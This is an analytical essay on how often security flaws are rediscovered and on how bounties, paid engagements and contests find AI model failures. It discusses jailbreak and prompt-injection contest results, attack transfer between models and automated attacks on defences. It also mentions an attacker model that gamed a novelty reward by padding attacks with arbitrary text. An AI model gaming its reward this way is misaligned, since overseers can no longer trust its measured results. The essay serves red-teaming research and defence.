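Fixing a flaw is worthwhile when the chance of rediscovery is above 2%, or above 12% if the fix alerts others to the flaw. Published estimates fall on both sides of 12%, so a difference of a few percentage points can determine whether looking for flaws does any good.

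*Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (Rescorla, 2005) questioned whether attackers would have found most of the flaws that well-meaning researchers report. According to Ozment's summary in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Rescorla counted the flaws found in four operating systems and saw no sign that the supply was running out. If the supply is nearly endless and people search at random, two searchers will seldom find the same flaw. Publishing fixes would then mostly alert attackers to flaws they would otherwise have missed.

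The tip-off is less of a problem for an AI model that runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can change the safeguards for every user at once. But it still wastes its money if nobody else would have found the failure.

The value of an outside report also depends on how soon the company's staff would have found the flaw. If staff are three times as likely as attackers to find it in any week, attackers will find it first only a quarter of the time.

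### Early counts

Ozment tested Rescorla's assumption using Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which sometimes credit more than one finder. To rule out teamwork, Ozment looked for a public report or an email in which a finder said they had worked independently. Of the 182 flaws with a credited finder, 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders. The second report came nine days after the first in one case and about 15 months after in another.

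This rate is probably too low. Microsoft usually released a patch within three months, after which people had little reason to report the flaw again. It also may not have credited everyone who reported the flaw before then. If Microsoft's staff and one outsider both found a flaw, Microsoft would credit only the outsider in its bulletin. On the other hand, Ozment left out 106 flaws for which Microsoft credited nobody, and including them lowers the rate to 4.9%.

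Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) looked at rediscovery while comparing bug bounties with the cost of hiring security staff. According to the coordination centre CERT/CC, they found that 15 of 668 flaws in Google's Chrome browser (2.25%) had more than one independent discoverer. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) cite the same work for an average of 4.6%. The two figures presumably rest on different counts, but even the higher one is less than half the rate Herr and colleagues themselves found for Chrome.

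### A correction

The first published rates from that project were higher still. On 21 July 2017, Herr and Schneier reported in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* that, in their analysis of more than 4,300 flaws, people independently discovered 15% to 20% at least twice within a year. They combined these rates with an estimate of how many flaws the US National Security Agency (NSA) was keeping secret. They suggested that rediscovery of those secret flaws might account for up to a third of the previously unknown flaws that attackers were caught using each year.

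Six days later, in *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) withdrew the claim about the NSA, because nobody outside government knows what kinds of flaws the agency collects. They also acknowledged that they had been wrong to trust the "duplicate" labels in the database for Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is based. Many of those duplicates came from ClusterFuzz, Google's automated testing system, which feeds junk data to a program until it crashes and then files its own reports. Others came from one person reporting the same flaw repeatedly.

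For the revised paper, Herr and colleagues checked Chrome's duplicates by hand and counted only those from two different parties. They also limited the sample to the stable version that most people use. They included only high- or critical-severity flaws for Chrome, Firefox and Android, but also included medium-severity flaws for the encryption library OpenSSL.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Found again | Rediscovery rate |
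|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | July 2015–November 2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The overall rate of 12.7% mostly reflects Chrome, which supplied two-thirds of the flaws. Two of the 57 OpenSSL flaws were rediscovered, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4% to 12%, so the figure doesn't show that OpenSSL's flaws are unusually hard to find. OpenSSL's records are also incomplete. Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found its most famous flaw, Heartbleed, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only Google's researcher. Counting Heartbleed as a rediscovery would raise OpenSSL's rate to about 5%.

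ClusterFuzz still counts as a finder in the corrected data if an outsider reported the same flaw. Herr and colleagues defend this by arguing that criminals can use similar software. That seems right, but it means some of Chrome's rediscoveries are flaws found by one person and by a machine that tests Chrome constantly. A company without such a system might record fewer duplicates even if its flaws were just as easy to find.

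Limiting the sample to serious flaws probably lowered the rates. The bounty platform Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9% of flaws in its most severe category, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two. Less severe flaws may be easier to find. They may also attract the many hunters who don't expect to find anything critical, an attitude Akgul and colleagues heard about in interviews.

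These rates allow a rough estimate of what useful finds cost. Finifter and colleagues report that Chrome's bounty programme cost about $580,000 over three years for 501 bounties, while Firefox's cost about $570,000 for 190. Dividing the cost per bounty by the rediscovery rate gives about $11,000 for each Chrome flaw that someone else would also have reported, and $21,000 for each Firefox flaw. The periods don't match exactly, and the totals exclude the cost of staff who read the reports and fix the flaws. Still, at these prices, bounties don't need to prevent many serious attacks to pay for themselves.

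### When the clock stops

Herr and colleagues describe their results as rates of rediscovery within a year, but they could rarely watch a flaw for a whole year. Once a company releases a patch, people stop reporting the flaw, although attackers may keep looking for it in copies that users haven't updated. Someone affiliated with OpenSSL told the researchers that an open-source project may release a patch in as little as seven days.

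How long a flaw stays open could make a large difference to its chance of being rediscovered. Suppose every flaw remained open to new reports for 60 days and 12.7% were rediscovered in that time. If the chance stayed constant, 56% would be rediscovered over a full year. The true figure would probably be lower, because people find the easy flaws early and the hard ones remain. Even so, a flaw that nobody fixes is more likely to be rediscovered than the published rates suggest.

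The early cut-off also complicates the paper's finding that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android occur within a month of the first report. This may happen because some flaws become easy to find at a particular moment, for example when a new technique spreads. But later rediscoveries would become rarer even if attackers kept finding flaws at a steady rate, because companies would have patched most of the flaws by then. As Herr and colleagues suggest, slower patching might also explain some of Android's high rate, since it would leave more time for a second report.

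### A private stock of exploits

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation could follow flaws for much longer. They obtained data on 207 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, from a private group they call BUSBY. The group had collected the exploits between 2002 and 2016 and kept most of the underlying flaws secret, so the researchers did not have to stop following them early because of a patch. They then checked which flaws other people had discovered and made public.

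Ablon and Bogart studied flaws held by a research group they call BUSBY, and concluded that outsiders discover about 5.8% of such a stock in a year and 0.87% in 90 days. Herr and colleagues found higher three-month rates of 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android. BUSBY's flaws may have been harder to find, since its researchers chose ones they could turn into working attacks. The researchers may also have searched differently. Ablon and Bogart note that automated tools often find different flaws than people do by reading code.

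However, part of the gap comes from how Ablon and Bogart calculated their rates. They divided the 14 years into intervals, worked out the percentage of the stock that became public in each, and took the median. In a small collection, many intervals have no discoveries and a few have several, and the median largely ignores those few. For 30-day intervals, the median was zero. If that were the monthly chance of rediscovery, none of the exploits would ever have become public, but about 40% had by the end of the 14 years.

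Another part of the same report suggests a higher rate. Ablon and Bogart estimate that an exploit survives for 6.9 years on average before someone else makes its flaw public, assuming a constant risk over time. This implies a 13.5% chance of discovery each year, or between 11% and 17% given the uncertainty in their estimate. The 13.5% figure is more than twice their headline rate and close to the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found.

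The match is partly luck, because the two studies measure different things. The survival estimate also covers only 127 of the 207 exploits. It leaves out some whose fate was uncertain and others that stopped working after developers rewrote the code, so the rate for all 207 would be lower than 13.5%. Even so, the RAND data only weakly support the view that rediscovery is rare.

Several exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stop working because the code changes, rather than because another researcher finds the flaw. Reporting a flaw prevents no attacks if a routine rewrite would have removed it before any attacker found it.

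### Are the second finders really independent?

Some apparent rediscoveries are the same discovery reported twice. CERT/CC warns that researchers talk to one another, and that a casual remark about a promising product can lead others to examine it. Bounties also give finders a financial motive to share flaws. CERT/CC has seen finders tell friends about a flaw before reporting it, so that several people could submit it and perhaps collect a larger total payment.

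Fashion may also lead researchers to the same flaws, even if they never speak to each other. Ozment describes how researchers turned to image-processing software in 2004 and published 22 flaws in graphics libraries between August and October. While a fashion lasts, duplicate finds are a good guide to the danger, because attackers can read the same news. They are a poorer guide to flaws in parts of a program that nobody is discussing.

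Mistaking an independent rediscovery for a leak can lead developers to disclose a flaw too soon. When OpenSSL's developers received a second report of Heartbleed, they suspected a leak and quickly made the flaw public. CERT/CC thinks more fixes might have been ready by then with better coordination.

### Do attackers find the same flaws?

Nearly everyone in these studies who was second to find a flaw reported or published it. Criminals and spies usually do neither, so the studies use the behaviour of honest researchers to estimate what attackers would discover.

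A 2023 analysis examined this substitution using 25,358 reports about Chromium and 6,066 about Firefox. As in the Harvard data, second reports of a flaw were most common soon after the first, with a long tail of later ones. The analysis also compared stable releases with development releases, the early versions that mainly testers use, and recommended that companies encourage bounty hunters to spend more time on development releases. A flaw fixed in a development release never reaches most users, so attackers have less time to find it and can't exploit it later against people who are slow to update.

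Company staff, outside hunters and attackers differed significantly in the kinds of flaws they found. This is encouraging for bounties, since outsiders would add little if they found only what staff were about to find. But it makes duplicate reports a less reliable way to predict attacks. Two hunters may often find the same flaw because they have similar tools and earn the same rewards, while an attacker looks for something else. A company could then have a high rediscovery rate among its reporters while the flaws attackers prefer remain unfixed.

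The evidence about attackers is thin because it includes only the 37 exploited flaws identified in Chromium and the 18 in Firefox. If half of the 18 Firefox flaws were of one type, that type's true share of exploited flaws could be anywhere from 26% to 74%. The data also include only flaws whose exploitation somebody noticed. Careful attackers who choose few targets are less likely to be caught, so their preferences may be missing.

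Leaks also provide some evidence. Herr and colleagues mention a set of stolen NSA tools that included five serious flaws, one of which someone else had discovered and used before the leak. That is a rate of 20%, but with only five flaws, the true rate could be below 1% or above 70%.

### When everyone uses the same AI tools

These rates come from before AI tools became common among bug hunters. Stenberg reported that by April 2026, nearly everyone who sent curl a security report had used AI to write it. In 2005, Ozment listed searchers' use of similar tools as a cause of rediscovery. Ablon and Bogart warn that even deeply buried flaws could overlap heavily if many researchers search in the same way.

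If half of a hunter's flaws came from an AI tool that gave everyone the same results, and the other half came from the hunter's own work, where each flaw had a 10% chance of rediscovery, the overall rediscovery rate would be 55%. Real AI tools are less uniform because their output varies between runs and people direct them differently, but even a modest amount of shared output could push the rate well above 12.7%.

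Cheaper searching also lets more attackers take part, which raises the chance that at least one of them finds a given flaw. The increase is smaller if they all rely on the same model.

Companies can also run the popular tools before each release and remove the flaws they find, which leaves hunters with flaws that take more unusual methods to find. The rediscovery rate among later reports might then fall, as long as the company can fix flaws as fast as the tools find them. Some open-source projects apparently can't, which is why HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty.

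So the old rates are probably too low for unfixed flaws that a widely used AI tool can find. They may still be roughly right for flaws that only an unusual specialist would notice. Treating 12.7% as the current rate for software in general would be a mistake. If an AI tool found a flaw in minutes, it would be safer to assume that somebody else will find it soon.

### How many flaws are left?

A low rediscovery rate could mean that a program has many flaws left, a common interpretation that Rescorla shared, or that its flaws are very hard to find, as Ablon and Bogart point out. If outsiders find 100 of a program's 1,000 equally easy-to-find flaws, a flaw that the company already knows about has a 10% chance of being among them. The chance is the same if they find 5 of another program's 50. The rate alone therefore doesn't show how many flaws a program has, but someone who also knows how many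 the outsiders found can estimate the total.

However, some flaws are easier to find than others, and the Harvard data hint at how much. If every Chrome flaw had the same chance of attracting another report, about 6% of the rediscovered flaws would have been found at least three times in total. The actual share was about 20%. For Android it was about 30%, compared with an expected 12%. Friends reporting together and differences in patching time could explain some of this, but many of these flaws were probably much easier to find than the rest.

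A high rate can therefore be falsely reassuring. If a program had 10 flaws that everybody finds and 990 that hardly anyone does, nearly every report would be a duplicate, and the company might conclude that it had found almost everything.

The number of remaining flaws also affects how much a fix helps, because an attacker may need only one. Suppose a program has three flaws and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding each. Fixing one lowers the attacker's chance of success from 27% to 19%. If the program has 50 such flaws, fixing one lowers it only from 99.5% to 99.4%. The same fix would help more if rediscovery were less likely, lowering the attacker's chance by 0.7 percentage points if each flaw had a 2% chance of being rediscovered, compared with less than 0.1 points at 10%.

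The gain is much larger when one repair removes many flaws. If 48 of the 50 share an underlying weakness, repairing it cuts the attacker's chance from 99.5% to 19%.

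## Do engagements, bounties and competitions find different AI failures?

A company that hires testers, runs a bounty and sponsors a competition will get three different lists of failures, but this doesn't show that the payment rule mattered, because two competitions or two teams of contractors would also produce different lists. A fair test would give all testers the same model, scope, access and hours, and assign each tester a payment rule at random. If testers chose their own rule, those who picked a bounty might be more skilled or more confident than those who picked an hourly wage.

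A brief search of the research literature turned up no such experiment in AI red teaming. The closest study of human testers is Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic paid 307 crowdworkers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, whether or not their attacks worked, and paid another 17 people $20 an hour. Some crowdworkers reused one template and changed a word or two each time. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to piecework, which rewards finishing quickly. That is plausible, but Anthropic didn't assign the pay at random, the two groups came from different recruitment websites, and the published results don't report the groups separately.

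In the same project, Anthropic also tested the models in-house and found successful types of attack, including one based on role-play, that were missing from the 38,961 attacks in the released data. The crowd made so many attempts that it probably missed these types because of what people tried rather than how long they tried. But this comparison is informal, and Anthropic's staff presumably knew more about the models, so pay may have had nothing to do with the difference.

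### Prize money per success

The table compares paid engagements with three events whose prize money and successes are public.

| Arrangement | Typical target | Unit of success | What the rules filter out | Prize money per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid engagement | An unreleased model, sometimes without safeguards | A finding that meets the client's definition | Domains the client didn't choose, and failures that take longer to find than the contract allows | None, because pay is for time |
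| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | Safeguards against chemical weapons questions | Answers to all eight questions | Other harms, and jailbreaks that fail on any question | $13,750 per winning team |
| Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest | Agents running on 22 models | One broken rule in one scenario on one model | A second weakness in the same scenario and model | About $2.80 |
| Gray Swan's late 2025 contest | Agents running on 13 models, attacked by prompt injection | One harmful action, which the reply must usually hide | Most attacks that the reply reveals | About $4.60 |

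Anthropic's price per success is nearly 5,000 times the spring contest's, mainly because the two organisers counted different things as successes. In Anthropic's challenge, 339 people passed the first of the eight levels. If each of them counted as a success, the price would fall from $13,750 to $162, for the same prize money and attacks.

The contests' price per failure would be higher if Gray Swan counted classes of failure instead of individual successes. The spring contest's most reusable template worked about 96 times across five models. At the average price, those successes cost about $266, although one repair to each model might have stopped them all. The average price also combines easy and hard targets. In the late 2025 contest, participants needed about 12 tries per success on Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 on Claude Opus 4.5.

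Prize money also leaves out most of the labour. Anthropic's $55,000 works out at about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours that participants spent, and nearly all of them earned nothing. If each of the 1.8 million attempts in the spring contest took one minute, participants worked for 30,000 hours. At $100 an hour, that labour would cost $3 million, or about $48 per success. At the same wage, the labour in Anthropic's challenge would cost $92,500 per winning team. The gap between the two events would then shrink from a factor of 5,000 to a factor of 1,900, though neither figure includes the organisers' staff.

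Labour is the main cost of paid engagements, but companies rarely publish it alongside the number of findings. At $100 an hour, OpenAI's 5,000 hours of red teaming on GPT-5 would cost $500,000. Outsiders can't calculate the cost per failure without knowing how many failures the testers found.

### People and automated search

Red teams can also spend their budget on automated search, which Nasr and colleagues compared with the people in their contest. They used 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and usually a defence. In the search, an AI model repeatedly revised earlier attacks using feedback on how close they had come to succeeding. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios within 800 queries, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

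The human figure pools attempts by up to about 500 people per scenario, while the automated search had only one run at each, with no restarts. As with repeated queries, a large group can be almost certain to succeed even if each member would probably fail. More runs would also have raised the automated search's success rate. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success, at least one of two runs would succeed about 90% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because a second run is more likely to fail on scenarios where the first failed.

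Comparing the search with individuals avoids this problem, but only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two people. Those three were probably more persistent than most contestants, and they didn't spend equal effort on every scenario. The participants didn't know whether a defence was running, whereas the search had access to some of the defensive filters' suspicion ratings for each attack.

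This comparison gives little reason to think that either people or software is generally better. It also doesn't show whether they find different failures, because it counts the scenarios in which each succeeded, and a person and a program that succeed in the same scenario may have exploited the same weakness or two unrelated ones. The result is also dated, because the search used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is far behind the best models of late 2026. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated attack, after months of development, succeeded against safeguards that people had attacked for thousands of hours with little success.

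### Attacks that work on several models

Two arrangements that test different models may still have overlapping findings, because one attack can work on both models. Dziemian and colleagues measured this by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks from the late 2025 contest on all 13 contest models and two others. Of the 44 attacks in their sample that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models.

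Attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, none worked on Opus and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although 25% to 64% worked on the more vulnerable models. Only 2.5% of the whole sample, or about 67 attacks, worked on Opus, and perhaps a third of those were attacks that had originally broken it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found the same asymmetry in the spring contest and that attacks also transferred well between models from the same developer.

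Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on strong models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Differences between scenarios may be a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern. Opus failed in only about a third of the scenarios, and those may have been the ones where every model was easiest to attack. The researchers reran each attack in its original scenario, so the attacks on Opus may have had an easier test than the rest. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which would make the attacks in the sample more transferable than attacks people developed on one model alone. A better comparison would use only scenarios in which every model failed.

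Developers can learn a lot about a weak model from attacks on a strong one, but much less the other way around. A company that red teams its weakest model because failures are easier to find there may collect thousands of attacks and learn almost nothing about its best model.

An attack that transfers to other models isn't necessarily one that other people would rediscover. Suppose a reader tricks a library's chatbot into revealing the ending of a novel, and the same trick then works on a bookshop's chatbot. The trick is reusable, but a second reader might never have thought of it. An attack can work on all 13 models even if only one person in 464 would ever have found it, and a hundred people might independently find an attack that works on only one model.

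The contest data contain little evidence about rediscovery. Only one of the five clusters of near-identical attacks described earlier had more than one author. That is 20%, but with so few clusters, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to above 70%.

Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies of attacks on the same model and scenario before their analysis, but they don't say how many there were. Even that count wouldn't separate people who copied each other from people who submitted the same text twice. OpenAI's announcements about its biology bounties don't include a duplicate rate either. A useful duplicate rate would need to show how many failure classes had more than one independent finder, and how long the company left each one open. Without such figures, it would be a mistake to assume that AI failures have the 12.7% rediscovery rate that Herr and colleagues found for software.

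### Payment and everything else

The three arrangements differ in much more than payment, and the effects of those other differences are better documented.

Scope is the clearest case. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, gave one AI attacker 45 versions of its instructions, adapted from texts that organisations had written for human testers, including those from the 2022 Anthropic project and the spring 2025 contest. The attacker made 22,500 attacks on five open models. Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and changing the target model shifted them by a factor of 1.31. Those shifts would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Both estimates are rough because the study covered only three kinds of harm and five models, but they suggest that the choice of harm matters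 nearly as much as the choice of model.

The effect of specific instructions depended on the subject. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general and 5.3% when they named a particular poison. Biology bounties may find few failures for the same reason. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions contained worked examples (21.7%, compared with 14.4% without them). This evidence is weaker because the instructions with examples also differed in other ways, but it fits Anthropic's experience of giving bounty participants sample questions.

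Feffer and colleagues list incentives among the thirteen ways in which red-teaming exercises vary, but they didn't test them.

Access can matter at least as much as scope. Nasr and colleagues tested their automated search against MELON, a defence that runs an agent twice and compares its actions. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence and 95% of the time with details of its design. An engagement in which testers learn how the safeguards work could therefore find more than a bounty in which they don't, even with the same testers and the same pay.

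The target made a large difference too. With no added defence, the same search succeeded every time against an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a median of 13 queries. Against GPT-5 Mini it succeeded 75% of the time, with a median of 58. A contest on Gemini 2.5 Pro and a bounty on GPT-5 Mini would therefore have very different success rates for reasons unrelated to prizes.

A few people make most of the attempts in a contest. Prizes may increase this concentration, but they evidently aren't needed to produce it. In Anthropic's crowdwork project, where nobody competed for prizes, about 50 of the roughly 300 workers supplied 80% of the attacks, nearly the same concentration as in the late 2025 contest. Some of the crowdworkers were also much more effective than others.

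Some of the best evidence on the effect of payment itself comes from AI attackers, because a researcher can set their reward exactly. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker that received a reward of 1 for each success and nothing otherwise. In three runs, its first-try success rate rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, while the diversity of its attacks fell to 61–63% of its starting level. The attacker resembles the tester in the 40-hour example who earns $20 per success and keeps adapting an attack that works.

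In two of the three runs, diversity rose well above its starting level during the first few updates before it began to fall. If people behave similarly, a short contest that pays per success might therefore discourage exploration less than a long one. However, Tava used only one reward, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rewarding success from the effect of training in general. It also measured how different the attacks' texts were, not how many failure classes they covered.

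Rewarding novelty can encourage attackers to make superficial changes. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an attacker model whose reward was the product of several scores, including success and diversity, so an attack had to be both successful and original to earn much. The model learned to make its attacks look more original by adding arbitrary text, and the researchers had to penalise length. A bounty that used software to judge novelty would give people the same opportunity to pad their attacks.

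### A decisive experiment

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), an experiment on writing, shows how researchers could randomly assign people to different payment rules. Some participants could earn a bonus if their work ranked among the most original. Others could earn one if their work met a quality standard, with no limit on the number of winners. The groups differed both in what the bonus rewarded and in whether people had to compete for it, so a red-teaming study would need to vary these separately to distinguish their effects.

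Suppose researchers recruit 250 red teamers, measure their skill on a few practice puzzles, and randomly divide them into five groups of 50 with a similar mix of skill. One group earns an hourly wage. Each of the other four works under a different combination of two rules. Either every success counts or only new failure classes do, and either everyone who qualifies is paid or only the top-ranked people are. All five groups attack the same model version for 20 hours with the same instructions and feedback, and the researchers set the prizes so that each group costs about the same. Software records every attempt, including those of people who find nothing.

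The main results should be how many failure classes each group finds and how much the groups' findings overlap. Overlap needs a baseline, because two groups with identical pay would also find different failures. The researchers could get one by splitting the hourly group in half and comparing the halves. If the two halves share 40% of their failure classes, and half of a bounty group also shares 40% with an hourly half, then the payment rule didn't change what people found, even though most of the findings differ. If the bounty half and the hourly half share only 15%, the payment rule probably did affect what people found.

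Judges would need to group the attacks without knowing which testers had submitted them, ideally by checking which attacks each fix stops. They would also need a clear definition of success. When Ganguli and colleagues asked several people to rate the same attacks, agreement between raters ranged from 0.32 to 0.55 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), depending on the raters and the rating scale. Using scenarios where a program can check what an agent did would avoid much of this disagreement.

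Participants in different groups may also share information. *Security Incentivization* (2026), which offered student teams different bonuses for secure code, acknowledges that this may have happened between its two groups. The problem could be worse with red teamers, who share techniques online. If an attack spread from one group to another, the groups' results would look more alike, which would hide some of the effect of their different pay. Researchers could look for near-identical wording across groups, but they would miss reworded attacks.

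Twenty hours may be too short to reveal some effects of pay. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that red teamers can get bored and stop looking for new attacks, and hourly pay might let them make little effort for weeks without anyone noticing. Fixing the hours also hides when people give up, which is one of the main things that payment can change. The researchers could address both problems by letting participants continue after the first 20 hours, under the same rules, for as long as they liked.

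Even then, the experiment would show only how payment affects people who have already agreed to attack a particular model. Payment also affects who takes part and which target they choose. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) estimates that a software bounty hunter's expected payoff from the nth bug in a programme is proportional to n^−0.45, which makes the tenth bug worth about 35% as much as the first. Hunters therefore have good reason to move on to another company. To measure these effects, researchers would have to advertise different payment rules to people at random, then compare who applied and what they found.

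At $100 an hour, the basic experiment's 5,000 hours would cost about $500,000, plus the judges' pay. A contest organiser could run a smaller version for little more than it already spends, by randomly assigning half of the entrants to earn points for every success and the other half to earn points only for new failure classes. The judges would have to sort successes into classes during the contest, because the second group would need to know which classes had already been found before planning its next attack.

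## How quickly do returns fall as testing effort grows?

Testers usually find fewer failures in an hour when other people have already spent a thousand hours on the same system, because the easy flaws have been found and the rest take longer. A discovery curve plots the number of distinct failures found against the effort spent. A developer can use its slope to judge whether doubling the budget would turn up many more failures or hardly any.

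### A simple discovery curve

Suppose a program has 40 flaws, and a tester has a fixed chance p of finding a particular flaw in each hour of work. As with repeated queries, the chance of finding it within n hours is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The sum of these chances over all 40 flaws is the number of flaws the tester can expect to find in n hours.

Now suppose ten of the flaws have a 10% chance per hour, ten have a 1% chance, ten have a 0.1% chance and ten have a 0.01% chance. The table assumes labour costs $100 an hour.

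| Total hours | Flaws found so far | New since the previous row | Labour cost per new flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.6 | 7.6 | $130 |
| 100 | 17.4 | 9.8 | $920 |
| 1,000 | 27.3 | 9.9 | $9,100 |
| 10,000 | 36.3 | 9.0 | $99,000 |

After the first row, each tenfold increase in hours adds nine or ten flaws, and each new flaw takes roughly ten times as many hours to find as those in the row before. The tester is still just as good at the job, but by the hundredth hour they have found all the flaws in the easiest group and spend most of their time looking for ones that take a hundred hours or more to find.

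How quickly returns fall depends on the mix of easy and hard-to-find flaws. If all 40 flaws had a 1% chance of being found per hour, the tester would find about 4 in 10 hours, 25 in 100 and practically all of them in 1,000. Returns would fall slowly over the first few dozen hours, and a moderate budget would be enough to find nearly all the flaws.

The same arithmetic gives the number of flaws an equally skilled attacker would find after the developer had fixed everything the tester reported. It is the sum, over all flaws, of the chance that the tester missed the flaw times the chance that the attacker finds it. After 100 hours of testing, an attacker who also spends 100 hours finds 3.3 of the remaining flaws on average. After 1,000 hours of testing, that attacker finds only 0.4, but one who also spends 1,000 hours finds 3.2. Late finds, which take many hours each, are therefore worth a lot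 against attackers with small budgets, and much less against attackers whose budgets grow as fast as the developer's.

### Automated testing of software

The clearest measurements come from automated testing, where effort is easy to count. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers (automated testers like Google's ClusterFuzz) on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. One set of 25 programs contained known vulnerabilities, and they fuzzed each of these 20 times, for six hours per run.

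Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new finds, so each additional find required multiplying the number of machines. Repeating old finds was much easier. The fuzzer could crash as many programs in under a minute on 512 machines as it had in nearly six hours on one.

Böhme and Falk estimated results for 512 machines by dividing the recorded times by 512, rather than by running that many. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly and lose no time doing so. In a small test of that assumption, 32 fuzzers that learned from their own discoveries but didn't share them did little better than 32 that learned nothing.

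The vulnerability counts also show only how many programs had failed, not how many flaws the fuzzer found in each one. Each of the 25 programs supplied one vulnerability to the count, and in a larger set of 263 programs the fuzzer stopped at the first crash. The evidence for falling returns within a single program comes from code coverage, meaning how much of the program's code the fuzzer had run. Coverage mostly followed the same pattern, and in some programs returns fell even faster. In one program, however, coverage jumped unexpectedly and then began a second steady climb, so a flat stretch doesn't prove that more testing would find nothing new.

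To illustrate the pattern, Böhme and Falk imagine that Google uses a hundred times as many machines as before and finds five new critical bugs. They put the chance that an attacker with twice as many machines as Google would find another at about 15% or less. That estimate looks too low. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, so five bugs is an average of 0.75 per doubling, which gives the attacker a roughly even chance of finding at least one.

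They explain the pattern the same way as in the 40-flaw example: a few flaws are very easy to find and many are very hard. The pattern disappears when every flaw is equally easy to find or only one is left. It also holds only for a given tool. One researcher commenting on the results noted that a better fuzzer, such as one given the input format a program expects, can reduce the effort needed to find a flaw by orders of magnitude. A developer whose curve has flattened may therefore gain more from changing the method than from more testing with the same one.

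### Adding people

People differ from one another more than copies of a fuzzer do. Brady, Anderson and Ball theorised in 1999 that testing removes only the minimum possible number of bugs for the uses that testers have explored, as Maillart and colleagues summarise it in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*. Each tester has different habits and skills, and so exposes the program to slightly different conditions, which may reveal flaws that earlier testers missed. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites the same work for the claim that returns fall quickly in large systems once the obvious bugs are gone.

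The 40-flaw example shows how much a tester with different strengths could add. After one tester has spent 100 hours, a second with the same strengths would find 3.3 new flaws in another 100 hours. The second would find 9.8 if the two testers' strengths were unrelated, so that a flaw's difficulty for one did not predict its difficulty for the other.

Maillart and colleagues tested the theory on 35 public bounty programmes that HackerOne hosted between late 2013 and February 2016. Weekly discoveries fell in proportion to t^−0.4, where t is the time since a programme's launch. At that rate, a programme receives about a fifth as many valid reports in its 52nd week as in its first. The fall was much steeper for individuals. The number of researchers who found a kth bug in the same programme fell in proportion to k^−1.85, so for every thousand who found a first bug, only about 14 found a tenth.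 When bugs were counted across all programmes, about 89 in every thousand found a tenth, so people who kept finding bugs often did so by moving to other programmes.

These numbers combine two effects. A researcher may stop finding bugs in a programme because the remaining ones are too hard to find, or because another programme looks more promising. Maillart and colleagues couldn't separate the two because they had no data on hours worked. But they found that each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme, which suggests that researchers leaving for other programmes explain part of the decline.

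Programmes with more researchers found slightly more bugs per person. The total number of bugs found was proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so twice as many researchers found 2.14 times as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues conclude that researchers complement one another, and they advise companies to recruit newcomers instead of working harder to keep people who have already done well. They also suggest treating a major software update like a new launch, because it gives researchers new code to search.

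The advice is sensible, but the 1.10 is weak evidence for it. Companies with more flaws probably attract more researchers. The data also come from payment records, so the headcount presumably leaves out researchers who found nothing. If everyone counted has found at least one bug, the total number of bugs will rise with the headcount even when most new researchers find nothing.

### Does finding flaws use them up?

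If returns to testing fall, reports of flaws in old software should eventually become less frequent. The simplest model in Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* assumes that every remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next. The rate of discovery then declines exponentially with time t, as N × b × e^(−bt), where N is the original number of flaws and b is a constant. Rescorla doubted that the supply of flaws was running out, and couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery in three of four operating systems.

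A slow decline in returns is easy to miss. In the 40-flaw example, testers would find an average of 1.6 new flaws between hours 500 and 750, and 1.3 in the next 250 hours. That difference is too small to distinguish from a constant rate, even though testers would by then have found most of the flaws they are ever likely to find.

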